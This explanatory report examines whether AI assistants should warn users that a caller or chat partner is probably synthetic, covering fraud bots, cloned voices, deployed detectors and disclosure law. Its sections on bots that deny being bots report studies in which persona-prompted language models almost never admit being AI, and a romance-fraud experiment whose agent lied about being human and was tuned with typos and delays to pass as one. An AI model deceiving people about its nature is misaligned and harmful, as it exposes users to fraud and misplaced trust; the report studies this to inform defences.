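# Should AI systems tell users that the other party in a conversation is probably synthetic?

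## What it means for the other party to be synthetic

An AI assistant can now listen to a phone call, take notes in a video meeting, read a chat that its user pastes in, or call a shop on the user's behalf. While doing so, it may pick up signs that the other party is a program, or a person using a machine-made voice or face. People disagree about whether the assistant should then tell the user. Some think it should, while others want it to warn about harm without mentioning whether the other party is synthetic. Others think the speaker and the channel are responsible for disclosure, or object to checking private conversations at all.

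This report is about third-party warnings, in which an assistant tells its user that someone else in the conversation is probably synthetic. Disclosure laws and a good deal of research deal with self-disclosure, in which an AI system or whoever runs it says that it is an AI. The company behind a bot knows that it is a bot, but an assistant warning about a stranger can only estimate this from outside, and the stranger may never learn of the estimate.

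If AI systems reliably disclosed that they were AI, most third-party warnings would be unnecessary. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put twenty versions of the question "are you an AI?" to six language models. When instructed only to be a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. With a simple persona ("you are Jane, aged 20"), the disclosure rate fell below 50% for most of them in text, and with an instruction never to admit to being AI, it fell below 1.5% for all of them. Newer models may do better, but fraudsters can keep using old ones. Gausen and colleagues also concede that disclosure in response to a question doesn't help people who never think to ask.

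### Five kinds of synthetic party

The other party is synthetic if its words, voice or face come from AI, whether or not a human directs the AI. This definition covers people and programs that have very little in common.

The first kind of synthetic party is a bot run by a fraudster. A bot is software that conducts its side of a conversation without a human choosing each reply. It suits romance-baiting, a fraud in which the criminal builds an intimate friendship by text over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people from inside such operations, most of them low-level workers, and finds that language models were already widely used there. It also describes an experiment in which 22 volunteers chatted for a week with a human operator and a language-model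 agent, both presented as human. The volunteers complied with the agent's requests 46% of the time, against 18% for the human's. The sample is small, and volunteers in a study differ from the lonely people with savings whom fraudsters target. But even a bot that is no more persuasive than a human is worth running if it costs the fraudster less.

Deepfakes are AI-generated audio, images or video that imitate a real person or pass for one. A human fraudster who uses a cloned voice or face still chooses every word himself; only the sound or picture is artificial. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an early case from 2019, in which fraudsters used a clone of a chief executive's voice to persuade his company's British subsidiary to transfer $243,000.

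Companies also use AI callers openly. When a customer asks, Google will phone a business to book an appointment, check the wait for a table or confirm a price. In the sample scripts in Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls*, the caller identifies itself as an automated service from Google.

Another case is the human who sends AI-drafted messages. A tenant might ask a chatbot to write a complaint to the landlord, read it over and send it. Romance fraudsters produce their scripts in much the same way, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The category has no clear boundary. It ranges from people who only have AI correct their grammar to people who paste in its replies unread and are effectively bots.

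The last kind is a person who speaks through a synthetic voice. ABC News' *A neurological disorder stole her voice* describes how Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress, addressed the House in 2024 through an AI clone of her voice. Travellers may also speak through synthetic voices. Google's *9 Pixel features for even easier phone calls* describes a tool that translates calls in what sounds like each speaker's own voice.

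How synthetic the other party is can change over the course of one relationship. In the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, junior staff make the first contact and spend weeks building trust, working from scripts and sometimes with AI translation. They may use deepfake tools for the occasional video call. Senior operators take over to extract the money. So "the other party is synthetic" can be true early in a conversation and false by the time the senior operators step in, when the danger is greatest.

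### Three separate questions

A user who wonders about a caller usually wants to know whether it is AI, whether it is who it claims to be, and whether it or whoever runs it means harm. Each of these can be true or false regardless of the others.

| Conversation | Is it AI? | Is it who it claims to be? | Does it mean harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's automated service asks a restaurant for its opening hours | Yes | Yes | No |
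| A fraudster orders a bank transfer in a chief executive's cloned voice | The voice only | No | Yes |
| A salesman using no AI claims to be calling "for Google" and pushes a bogus marketing scheme | No | No | Yes |
| A congresswoman speaks through a clone of her own voice | The voice only | Yes | No |
| A man presses his elderly mother, in his own voice, to sign over her house | No | Yes | Yes |

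Listeners do badly on the first two questions. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a paper on whether a voice can identify a person, reports an experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person in about 80% of trials, but they correctly identified recordings as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. A clone of a daughter's voice can therefore fool her parents, who would naturally judge by whether it sounds like her.

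Software also has to handle the questions separately. *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), published by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, describes ixi-O, a call assistant from the South Korean operator LG Uplus that runs several models on the user's phone. One turns speech into text, another judges whether the text resembles known phone frauds, and a separate module checks the voice for signs of synthesis. Of the last two, only the fraud model could catch the bogus marketing call in the table. The voice module would probably flag the congresswoman's voice, correctly, though nobody would be in danger. Neither model establishes who is calling. That takes authentication, a signal that doesn't depend on how the caller sounds or looks, such as a call back to a number the user already has.

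### Where an assistant meets the problem

On a live call, the assistant has sound, perhaps a phone number, and very little time. *SENTRY* (2026), which describes a detector for streaming call audio, points out that the money would be gone by the time anyone could analyse a recording. LG Uplus built its voice check to work during the call. It needs about five seconds of speech before it can show a pop-up, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*.

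In a video meeting, the other party's face can be checked as well as their voice. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips did not quite match the voice, or a cough was heard but not seen. The apparent aim was usually access to the employer's network rather than a quick payment. Meetings also tend to include several people, so an alert on a shared screen accuses someone in front of colleagues. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop have added continuous fraud and agent detection to live conversations.

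A pasted chat usually involves little urgency, but it also gives the assistant little evidence. The assistant sees only the text the user selected, without a voice or phone number, although the user may have shared it because something felt wrong. The text itself can look innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three popular moderation filters, which screen text for harmful content, and the filters flagged none of them. The filters were not built to detect AI authorship, so this is weak evidence about whether a detector could, but it does show that much of a fraud can consist of messages that seem friendly when read one at a time.

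An agent acting for its user is in an odder position because the user isn't there. Google (2025) describes a feature that telephones nearby shops about an item a shopper has asked for, then sends the shopper a summary by text or email. If a bot picks up at the shop, the agent has to decide alone whether to carry on, and its user will hear about the bot afterwards or not at all. The shop, in turn, may receive calls from AI. *The agentic caller always rings at scale* (McConvey, 2026) reports that AI callers can pass for ordinary customers and use up a company's support staff at scale. *SENTRY* raises the possibility of so many synthetic calls that real customers can't get through, which would do damage even if no employee were fooled.

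### What an assistant can do about it

Silence is the mildest response, but the user can't tell from it whether the assistant checked and found nothing, found something too weak to mention, or never checked.

The next option is to answer honestly when the user asks something like "does this sound like a bot to you?" The assistant gives its estimate and says how unsure it is. Advising the user to verify goes a little further. "Before you send anything, ring your daughter on the number you have for her" is sound advice whether the voice belongs to a machine, an impostor or the daughter, so the assistant doesn't have to judge whether it is AI.

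An assistant giving an unprompted warning may interrupt to say that the voice is probably synthetic, as the ixi-O pop-up does, or that the call looks like fraud, as Samsung's phones do. SamMobile (2025) describes two levels of Samsung alert, a yellow "Suspicion" alert with a tone and a vibration, and a higher-level red "Warning" alert. A designer could choose an alert's strength separately from its content, pairing a gentle alert with a claim about AI or a loud one with a claim about fraud.

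The strongest response is to end or block the conversation. Google tells business owners to hang up on anyone pretending to call from Google, which leaves the decision with a person. If an assistant hangs up by itself, or a network never connects the call, the user doesn't get to decide and may have no chance to notice a mistake.

### Errors and base rates

A detector is a program that estimates from text, sound or video whether the source is synthetic. A false positive occurs when it flags a real human as synthetic, and a false negative occurs when it fails to flag a synthetic party. Making a detector more sensitive generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

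How much either error matters depends on the base rate, the share of conversations of a given kind in which the other party is synthetic. The rate could be tiny for calls from numbers in the user's address book and might be large for unsolicited investment tips. The same detector would then deserve very different amounts of trust in the two settings.

A term like "true positive" applies only to the question of whether the other party is AI. When a detector flags a translated call, the flag is a true positive because the voice is synthetic, but it is a bad warning if the user takes it to mean fraud. A detector can therefore score very well at identifying AI and still mislead users.

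### The scale of AI-assisted fraud

The most widely quoted American figures come from the FBI, whose complaint centre received 22,364 complaints connected to AI in 2025, with reported losses of about $893 million. That is roughly 2% of the year's million or so complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment, accounted for $30 million, romance and confidence fraud for $19 million, and employment fraud for almost $13 million. "Distress" calls, in which a caller uses a relative's cloned voice to beg for money, are probably the best-known example of the problem, and victims reported losing just over $5 million to them. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses.

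These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That definition leaves out victims who never suspected a cloned voice, and it could well include people who lost money on a bogus "AI trading" scheme run entirely by humans. The label can also cover a fake celebrity video or a single phishing email, so it doesn't show that the victim ever had a conversation with a synthetic party. The breakdown by type of crime accounts for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints. The bureau has no comparable AI totals for 2023 or 2024, so the numbers can't show a trend.

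The FBI thinks the count is low. Investment fraud as a whole cost over $8 billion, and the bureau takes the gap between that and $632 million as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The gap alone can't show this, since it would look the same if most investment fraud used no AI. The interviews by Gressel and colleagues are better evidence for the bureau's view, because they come from people who saw the tools in use.

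Many victims also never complain to anyone. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct for this and estimated total losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have multiplied both FBI figures by the same factor. If so, any problems with the FBI's AI label also affect the federation's AI estimate.

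Counts from detectors can also be unreliable. The GSMA case study reports about 5,500 manipulated-voice calls a month for LG Uplus, but the GSMA's web page on the same system, *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*, gives that figure as the total for the first month. The web page also credits the voice check with preventing 290 billion won of damage. If that refers to the same 5,500 calls, it averages about 53 million won a call, which is plausible only if nearly every flag was correct and nearly every flagged call would have ended in a large theft.

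The most useful figure for designing a warning would be the base rate, or how often the other party is synthetic. Neither complaints nor detections provide it. Complaints to the FBI come from conversations that went wrong, but the base rate also includes uses of AI that nobody has reason to report, such as booking restaurants, translating calls and tidying up emails.

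## The case for telling the user

Supporters of third-party warnings give three main reasons. First, people decide what to reveal and whom to trust based partly on whether they think they are talking to a human, so an assistant that withholds a well-founded suspicion leaves its user deceived. Second, the assistant works for the user and may detect signs that the user can't. Third, a fraudster's bot won't identify itself, so the user has to find out from another source.

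Many of the people who make these arguments ask for less than a third-party warning. The best-known philosopher among them wanted AI-made content to be marked, and the phone companies that offer third-party warnings combine them with fraud warnings.

### The right to know

A woman who tells a new friend about her divorce or her savings assumes the friend is a person. If the friend is a program, she might have said less had she known, and she would certainly have wanted the choice. The person running the bot is deceiving her, but an assistant that works for her and doesn't mention strong evidence that the friend is a program helps the deception continue.

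*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, says that people who don't realise they are talking to AI may trust its advice too readily, give away sensitive information or fall for a fraud. The researchers also surveyed 503 people in Britain, and 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of the examples respondents gave came from customer service, and very few involved fraud, so a right to know would mostly apply to conversations where nobody is attempting fraud. However, having once been unsure is only weak evidence that a person wants a warning.

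The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) made the moral case in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay for The Atlantic, where he accused companies that generate fake people of "an immoral act of vandalism". He compared fake people to counterfeit money, which harms more people than the one left holding the fake note. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he argues that the damage to human trust will be enormous even if people learn reliable ways of exposing the fakes. He also thought fake people put democracy at risk, because it depends on informed consent. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, points out that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had raised similar concerns in The Economist.

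Dennett aimed his remedies mostly at the makers. He wanted to outlaw creating or "passing along" counterfeit people, with severe penalties for disabling watermarks. The watermark would resemble the hidden pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes, and phones, computers and televisions would carry software that interrupts a marked fake with a warning. This software would warn users about someone else, but it would detect only the maker's mark and wouldn't judge a voice or writing style, so a fraudster's unmarked bot would get through. If, as Dennett argued, reliably exposing fakes doesn't save trust in general, an assistant that exposes some of them won't either, although it might still protect its user's money.

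Some readers of Daily Nous thought Dennett was contradicting himself by calling convincing bots counterfeit, because his earlier philosophy allowed people to treat a system as having beliefs whenever that helped them predict what it would do. Another reader replied that even if a machine had beliefs in this sense, it still should not pass as a human. The reply seems correct, and it also applies to the right to know, because the woman with the new friend has a false belief about who is listening whether or not the program has a mind.

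Biometric Update's *No longer taking phone calls?* describes a simpler proposal from Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier. Companies would put every AI voice through a ring modulator, the effect used for the Daleks' voices in *Doctor Who*, so that listeners would recognise AI within a second in any language. Like Dennett's watermark, this works only if whoever makes the voice cooperates.

### A week with a friendly bot

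The romance-baiting study by Gressel and colleagues shows how much people will give a bot they take for a human. The researchers recruited 36 volunteers, mainly through a university. Four took part only in a pilot and ten later dropped out, leaving 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. The participants believed they were joining a study of how people form relationships online. Each messaged both a human and a language-model agent on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each.

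The human partners had six hours of training, and the agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a seven-day plan drawn from fraudsters' playbooks and victims' chats, though the friendship stayed platonic. Instant answers in long, tidy paragraphs would have revealed that the agent was a chatbot, so the researchers used software to split its replies into short bursts, add small typos, delay answers by a few minutes and take it offline at night. When a volunteer went quiet for a long time, the agent could send a light message to restart the chat.

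By the end of the week, the volunteers trusted the agent more than the human, and the difference in overall trust scores would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). The agent also scored higher on emotional trust and on how connected the volunteers felt. It scored higher on two other scales, one of them measuring reliability, but those differences could be due to chance. The volunteers sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the agent.

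On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the fake investment platform. About ten volunteers (46%) complied with the agent's request and about four (18%) with the human's. The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may account for part of the gap. The human partners were also doing this as part of their regular jobs, without a real fraudster's months of practice. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over savings.

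How well the deception held up matters more for the right to know. Nearly all of the few volunteers who had doubts talked themselves out of them. When the agent forgot one volunteer's name, it blamed a bad memory, and the volunteer accepted the excuse. Another volunteer asked outright whether it was using AI to reply, and believed its answer that it was typing between work projects. After the reveal, this volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

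When the researchers then revealed that one of the two partners was AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one, where guessing would have given about 11. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, with people reinterpreting oddities they had earlier explained away. If so, the oddities were there all week, but the volunteers had no reason to look for them. This is encouraging for third-party warnings, which would give people a reason. But the volunteers knew that exactly one partner was AI, and a user warned during a real call wouldn't have that certainty. Nobody received a warning during the week, so the experiment can't show whether one would have stopped anybody from installing the app.

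### Bots that deny being bots

Users can't rely on asking a bot whether it is AI, so asking doesn't replace a warning. Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's instructions, including the human persona, to three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7). They then asked each model five plain questions about whether it was AI, repeating each question 20 times. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was AI.

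These models are old now, but the pattern persists in somewhat newer ones. *RealityTest* gave 17 text models a role but no instruction about their identity. When people asked directly, the models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. The researchers then told the text and speech models that disclosed most often never to say that they were AI, which cut disclosure to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed almost 90% of the time when it had no role, but less than 5% of the time under this instruction.

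A company can also use an instruction to make its bot more likely to disclose that it is an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in roles such as neurosurgeon and financial adviser. The models acknowledged being AI in 22.7% of responses. Adding a line that told them to answer honestly about their true nature raised the rate to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%.

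A fraudster won't add such a line, so someone other than the bot has to warn the user. The user's assistant could do it, but so could a dating site, a phone network or a bank. The three moderation filters that missed the romance-baiting dialogues would not help. Gressel and colleagues generated the 250 dialogues for the test, each covering a week of friendly chat before any request for money. The filters flagged some of them (OpenAI's flagged 18.8%), but always for an innocent message, such as affectionate teasing classed as harassment. Open threats are easier to catch, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of dialogues imitating tax fraud.

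Gressel and colleagues want software that follows a whole conversation and looks for signs such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of money. They would also give users tests to try on a partner they suspect, such as counting or spatial puzzles that humans solve better than language models do. Their proposal is closer to a third-party warning than anything Dennett proposed, although the user would still do some of the testing. The puzzles may not work for long, because language models keep getting better at them.

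### What the assistant can notice

If an interpreter realised that the voice on the line was a recording, the client would expect the interpreter to say so, and would be annoyed to learn later that they had kept quiet. It seems reasonable to expect the same of an assistant that works for its user. A good interpreter wouldn't mention every faint hunch, so the expectation only covers suspicions based on some evidence.

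The assistant may well have evidence that the user lacks. According to Asia Business Daily's *Free AI Phishing Blocker*, LG Uplus says that voice synthesis creates abnormal high frequencies that the human ear can't detect. Software can also compare a message with one from weeks earlier, which few people would do when talking to someone they like.

An app that listens for signs that the other party is synthetic also spares the user the awkwardness of asking, at least until it raises an alarm. *RealityTest* asked about 750 people what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the replies, and did so less often in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might take offence.

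### How ixi-O warns during a call

LG Uplus's call assistant ixi-O is one of the clearest working examples of a third-party warning. According to the GSMA case study, it detects the parts of a call in which someone is talking, transcribes them, and passes the text to a fraud model. LG Uplus trained this small language model on records of real phone frauds from the police and the National Forensic Service, with personal details removed. A separate module, Anti-DeepVoice, analyzes the audio itself. If either the fraud model or Anti-DeepVoice detects something suspicious, the phone sounds an alert and shows a pop-up.

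Anti-DeepVoice checks for unnatural pronunciation and abnormal frequency patterns, according to The Asia Business Daily. LG Uplus trained it on about 3,000 hours of audio from some 2 million calls. That averages just over five seconds a call, about the five seconds of speech the detector needs. Its training may therefore have covered very little of how a voice changes over a long conversation.

A November 2026 update made the warnings more informative, according to *LG유플러스, 보이스피싱 의심땐 가족에 문자로 알린다* (정, 2026). The screen now shows the suspected type of fraud, such as a fake official or a kidnapping threat, and the reason for the suspicion, such as an AI-altered voice or a match with a voice from earlier frauds. The user can press a button to end the call and report it. The app can also text up to ten relatives the user has registered, and staff in LG Uplus shops help customers check a story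 with the real family member or bank.

김 (2026), in *LGU+, 우리은행과 보이스피싱 막는다…‘익시오’ 위험정보 실시간 연계*, reports that LG Uplus now also passes ixi-O's fraud alerts to Woori Bank, which then watches the customer's transactions more closely and may ask for extra proof of identity. This could protect someone who ignores the pop-up, but it also means that a false alarm can affect the customer's banking after the call ends.

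### What LG Uplus's figures leave out

The GSMA case study reports that ixi-O is 95% accurate and makes about 5,500 detections a month. It isn't clear which detector the accuracy figure describes. The GSMA applies it to the whole system, whereas Biometric Update quotes LG Uplus's head of speech technology claiming over 95% for fake-voice detection. Neither source describes the test calls or gives a false positive rate. Accuracy normally means the share of all cases classified correctly, so if 95 of every 100 test calls were harmless, a system that never warned anyone would also be 95% accurate.

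Companies use the word "accuracy" loosely. Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025) reports that the call-warning service of KT, a rival operator, analysed about 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 with an accuracy of 91.6%. If the service had been wrong about 8.4% of all those calls, it would have made about 1.2 million mistakes in six months. KT was probably measuring something narrower, perhaps the share of its warnings that proved correct.

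The 5,500 detections could include false positives, and they leave out every synthetic voice that the detector missed. According to the GSMA's web page, ixi-O also flags an average of 2,000 suspicious calls a month. If the two counts are comparable, most of the calls with a flagged voice can't have triggered the fraud model, although the comparison is rough because the app was gaining users at the time. Some of those calls may have been frauds that the model missed, and others may have been harmless automated callers or real people on bad lines. A user who gets a pop-up would want to know which of these explanations is the most common.

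Other companies offer similar warnings. Biometric Update describes a call assistant from the American firm Hiya that answers unknown callers itself, asks for their name and purpose, and decides whether to connect them. It can check for a synthetic voice and alert the user during the call. Hiya argues that the voice check covers a gap in the systems that authenticate phone numbers, since a fraudster with a cloned voice may call from a number that looks legitimate.

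Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year* reports that in February 2026 South Korea's science ministry also urged the public to turn on the call-warning services of Samsung and the three national operators. By the ministry's description, only KT and LG Uplus check for AI-altered voices. Samsung and SK Telecom judge a call by what the caller says, so the ministry was recommending fraud warnings in general more than warnings about AI.

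### A pasted chat from an online date

Text gives an assistant less evidence. Suppose a woman has spent six weeks messaging a man from a dating app who says he is an engineer working abroad. They have had one two-minute video call, and he has twice put off meeting her. Now he wants her to send him $8,000 to invest for them both. She pastes the whole conversation into an AI assistant and asks whether he is real.

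An assistant that says flatly "this is a bot" because the messages read like a chatbot's is relying on poor evidence. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work to polish, translate or draft messages. None reported a bot that handled the whole friendship, and one reason was that forced labour was still cheaper. Bots have probably become cheaper since then, but a human fraudster using a chatbot would still send polished messages, as would an honest man who is nervous about his English.

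The verdict would also be easy to disprove. If she phones him and a human answers, she will conclude that the assistant was wrong and may trust him more than before. The opposite verdict, "he's human", might well be true but could do even more harm, because she would probably take it as permission to send the money.

Refusing to guess avoids both mistakes. "I can't tell from messages whether someone is real" is accurate, but the assistant has just processed six weeks of evidence and shared none of it with the user. She may assume that nothing looked wrong. The filters that missed the romance-baiting dialogues had less evidence to work with, because nobody in those dialogues had asked for money yet.

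A more useful answer might read: "I can't tell whether a person or a program wrote these messages. Some look AI-written, but plenty of people use AI to write. I'm more concerned that he became close to you very quickly, has twice put off meeting and is now asking for money, which is a common pattern in romance fraud. I wouldn't send anything yet. A short video call won't prove who he is, because faces can be faked. I suggest asking to meet in person and showing these messages to your bank or someone you trust."

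She can check this evidence against her own memory of the six weeks. The answer presents AI involvement as uncertain and the danger as much more certain, which is what the messages support. If he is honest, waiting does him little harm.

Mentioning AI is still useful here. The operations that Gressel and colleagues studied routinely made brief "verification" calls with a swapped face. A woman who wondered only whether a human was behind the messages might have taken the two-minute call as proof. One of the puzzles for exposing bots would have misled her in the same way, since a human fraudster can solve it.

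But she did ask, which makes this an easy case. If she had pasted in the messages only for help with a reply, the assistant would have needed a good reason to bring up fraud, and the request for $8,000 is one. If he had never mentioned money, the assistant would have had little evidence beyond his writing style, and a warning could have turned her against an honest man for using a chatbot.

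## The case for warning about harm and not about machines

In the dating example, the man's request for $8,000 was a much better reason to warn the woman than the style of his messages. Some designers of warning systems apply the same reasoning to conversations in general. They think an assistant should watch for what the other party is trying to get the user to do, and react the same way whether that party is a human or a program.

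### Judging the request

Someone who reads a bank code to a fraudster loses the same money whether the fraudster is a person or a bot. The FBI connects AI to only about 4% of reported losses from internet crime. Even if the true share is several times higher, most of the money is lost to frauds that a check for AI would miss.

Synthetic voices are also common in harmless calls. The National Consumer Law Center (2024), an American group that represents low-income consumers, gives the examples of a pharmacy announcing that a prescription is ready and an airline reporting a delay. Users don't need a warning about such calls.

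Users can also check a suspicious request for themselves. If a phone reports abnormal frequencies in a voice, the user has to trust the software. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who wants gift cards as payment for a delivery. A user warned about that request has heard it herself and can ask whether a real courier would make it. The same goes for a caller who wants a one-time passcode or tells her to keep the call secret from her family.

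None of these requests proves fraud. A finance director may have good reasons to keep a takeover secret, and a daughter abroad may really have lost her wallet. But the user can check either story by calling back.

### How Google's Scam Detection works

Google's Scam Detection applies this approach to phone calls. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes it as an alert for speech patterns commonly associated with fraud, and doesn't present it as a test for AI voices. On Pixel 9 and later phones, Gemini Nano, a small language model, analyses the conversation on the phone itself, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*. Older Pixels use other machine-learning models. If a scam seems likely, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a notification, and the user can tap "End call" or "Not a scam". Google says the phone doesn't store the conversation or send it anywhere.

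The call feature is off by default, while the equivalent for text messages is on. Google says this is because call audio is more ephemeral than messages, which phones store anyway. The phone beeps at the start of a monitored call and every few minutes after that, so that everyone on the line knows about the monitoring.

Scam Detection never runs on calls with the user's contacts. This spares friends and relatives, but it also exempts a fraudster who fakes a relative's number. Google tries to catch that trick with a separate feature called fake call detection. As of August 2026, Scam Detection covered only incoming calls, according to Android Authority's *Pixel phones could soon monitor outgoing calls for scams, too* (2026), so a fraudster could avoid it by persuading the victim to call back.

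By December 2026 the feature was available on eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung Galaxy phones in the United States, Canada, India and Japan (Sharma, 2026, *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*).

Google illustrates the benefit of its warning with the story of Majik B., an IT professional. A caller who seemed to be from his bank knew his name and address and asked about a suspicious charge. The warning made him hang up and check his bank's app, where he found no such charge. Google chose this story, so it shows only that the feature can work. Still, the warning would have helped him just as much whether the voice was human or synthetic.

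Some of Android's other protections respond to what the user does during a call. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a pilot in which the phone shows a warning if someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen and talking to a number outside their contacts. They then have to wait 30 seconds before continuing, which gives panic time to fade. Sharma reports that during calls with unknown contacts, Android now also stops people from turning on developer options, which can expose a phone to intruders. These measures work equally well against humans and bots, and the phone doesn't have to interpret anything the caller says.

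Google is also moving towards more ambitious judgements. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an opt-in mode for Google Messages that uses cloud-based Gemini models to assess an unknown sender's intent.

### Errors in fraud warnings

Google's help page says Scam Detection isn't 100% accurate, but gives no error rate. Elsewhere the company cites a survey of early users and a count of more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month across all its Android defences. That count covers everything those defences blocked or flagged, so it includes any false alarms.

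Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature* describes an early test, in November 2024, that went badly. A colleague called the reviewer from a hidden number, pretended to be from a bank, offered a prize in return for gift cards and asked for a wire transfer. No alert appeared, even when the reviewer read out a Social Security number. A script supplied by Google triggered the alert in one of two attempts. Google said it preferred to warn people only when it was almost certain, because they would start to ignore an alert that was often wrong.

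The test is now two years old, and the staged calls may not have resembled real fraud. *Google's Scam Detection feature is expanding to even more Android brands* (Gangwar, September 2026) still called the feature "clearly not perfect", but cited the same test as evidence.

*It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) tested five language models that judged phone calls as they unfolded. Three of them, including GPT-4o, caught every scam. On artificial calls, however, between 23% and 30% of the alerts from most of the models were false. When the models judged completed calls, that share fell to 5% or less. But a warning has to arrive before the user pays, when an honest call may still sound suspicious.

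*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tests its system for false positives on 76 harmless conversations that the researchers wrote to open the way scams often do. The system flagged five, or 6.6%, and had the most trouble with friendly chats that began with a message to a wrong number. The researchers call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for false alarms in use. But with so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8% to 14.5%, so the true rate could be twice as high. False alarms are also serious for the other party, since most people would rather be suspected of using AI than of fraud.

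### Callers who speak through a device

A person who can't speak may type words into a device that reads them aloud over the phone. In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires the recipient's prior consent for calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Read literally, the law could require someone who speaks through a device to get a friend's consent before calling.

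In August 2024 the FCC proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities, published in the Federal Register that September. They could make calls using any technology that helps them communicate, without following the Act's consent and identification rules, as long as the calls contained no telemarketing or unsolicited advertising. They wouldn't have to prove their disability, because the FCC thought requiring proof could be burdensome and invade their privacy. The FCC expected few such calls, mostly to friends and family, and saw no grounds yet to fear abuse, but it asked whether fraudsters might exploit the exemption.

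The Act allows exemptions for calls to mobile phones only if the recipient pays nothing for the call, and the FCC acknowledged that callers can't know whether the recipient pays. The National Consumer Law Center and 25 other organisations supported the aim of the exemption but doubted that it would work, since some prepaid plans still limit customers' minutes. They preferred another option the FCC had raised, defining "artificial voice" to exclude assistive devices.

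The groups argue that when a person with a speech disability uses a device to make their words audible, as most people use a voice box, the words are still the speaker's own. They compare the device to a prosthetic implant and say its output is "just as much the voice of the individual" as speech produced by the body.

This is convincing for a device that reads out what someone has typed. It becomes less convincing as software supplies more of the wording, for example by turning two typed words into a polite paragraph, although the person still decides whether to send it. The FCC worried instead that a new definition would let telemarketers escape the rules on prerecorded voices by having a live agent choose which recordings to play, which it had already ruled they can't do. The groups' version would cover only people with disabilities who rely on the technology.

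Neither solution would stop a detector from flagging the call. Suppose a man with motor neurone disease uses a speech device to phone a new dentist. After a few seconds, the receptionist's phone shows a "synthetic voice" alert. The alert is correct, but the receptionist may well take it to mean fraud and hang up, especially if there are long pauses while he types. He can explain that he uses a speech device, but a fraudster could say the same. He might face this suspicion every time he calls a stranger. A legal exemption would protect him from lawsuits but wouldn't prevent the alert. The FCC raised a related concern in an inquiry into call analysis, when it asked whether detection tools might block callers like him.

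A phone that warned about fraud would treat a caller who speaks through an assistive device like anyone else. It would show the receptionist no warning while he booked an appointment, but it would raise an alert if he asked for the practice's banking password. Adding a note to a synthetic-voice alert that the caller may be using an assistive device wouldn't help the receptionist tell him from a fraudster using a cloned voice, because the same note would appear for both.

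### Which AI calls need a disclosure

The consumer groups still consider AI relevant. In further comments in November 2024, the National Consumer Law Center proposed requiring callers to disclose AI when a call is likely to deceive the recipient about who is calling or whether a human is speaking.

In their earlier comments, the groups say that a simple pharmacy notice in a generic voice needs no disclosure during the call. A ticket company could likewise use a generic voice to tell a customer that a Taylor Swift concert has a new time, if the customer has agreed to automated calls. To use Swift's voice, it would also need her permission and the customer's consent to calls from her. But when AI holds a conversation with the recipient, as in debt collection or telemarketing, the groups want a disclosure at the start of every call.

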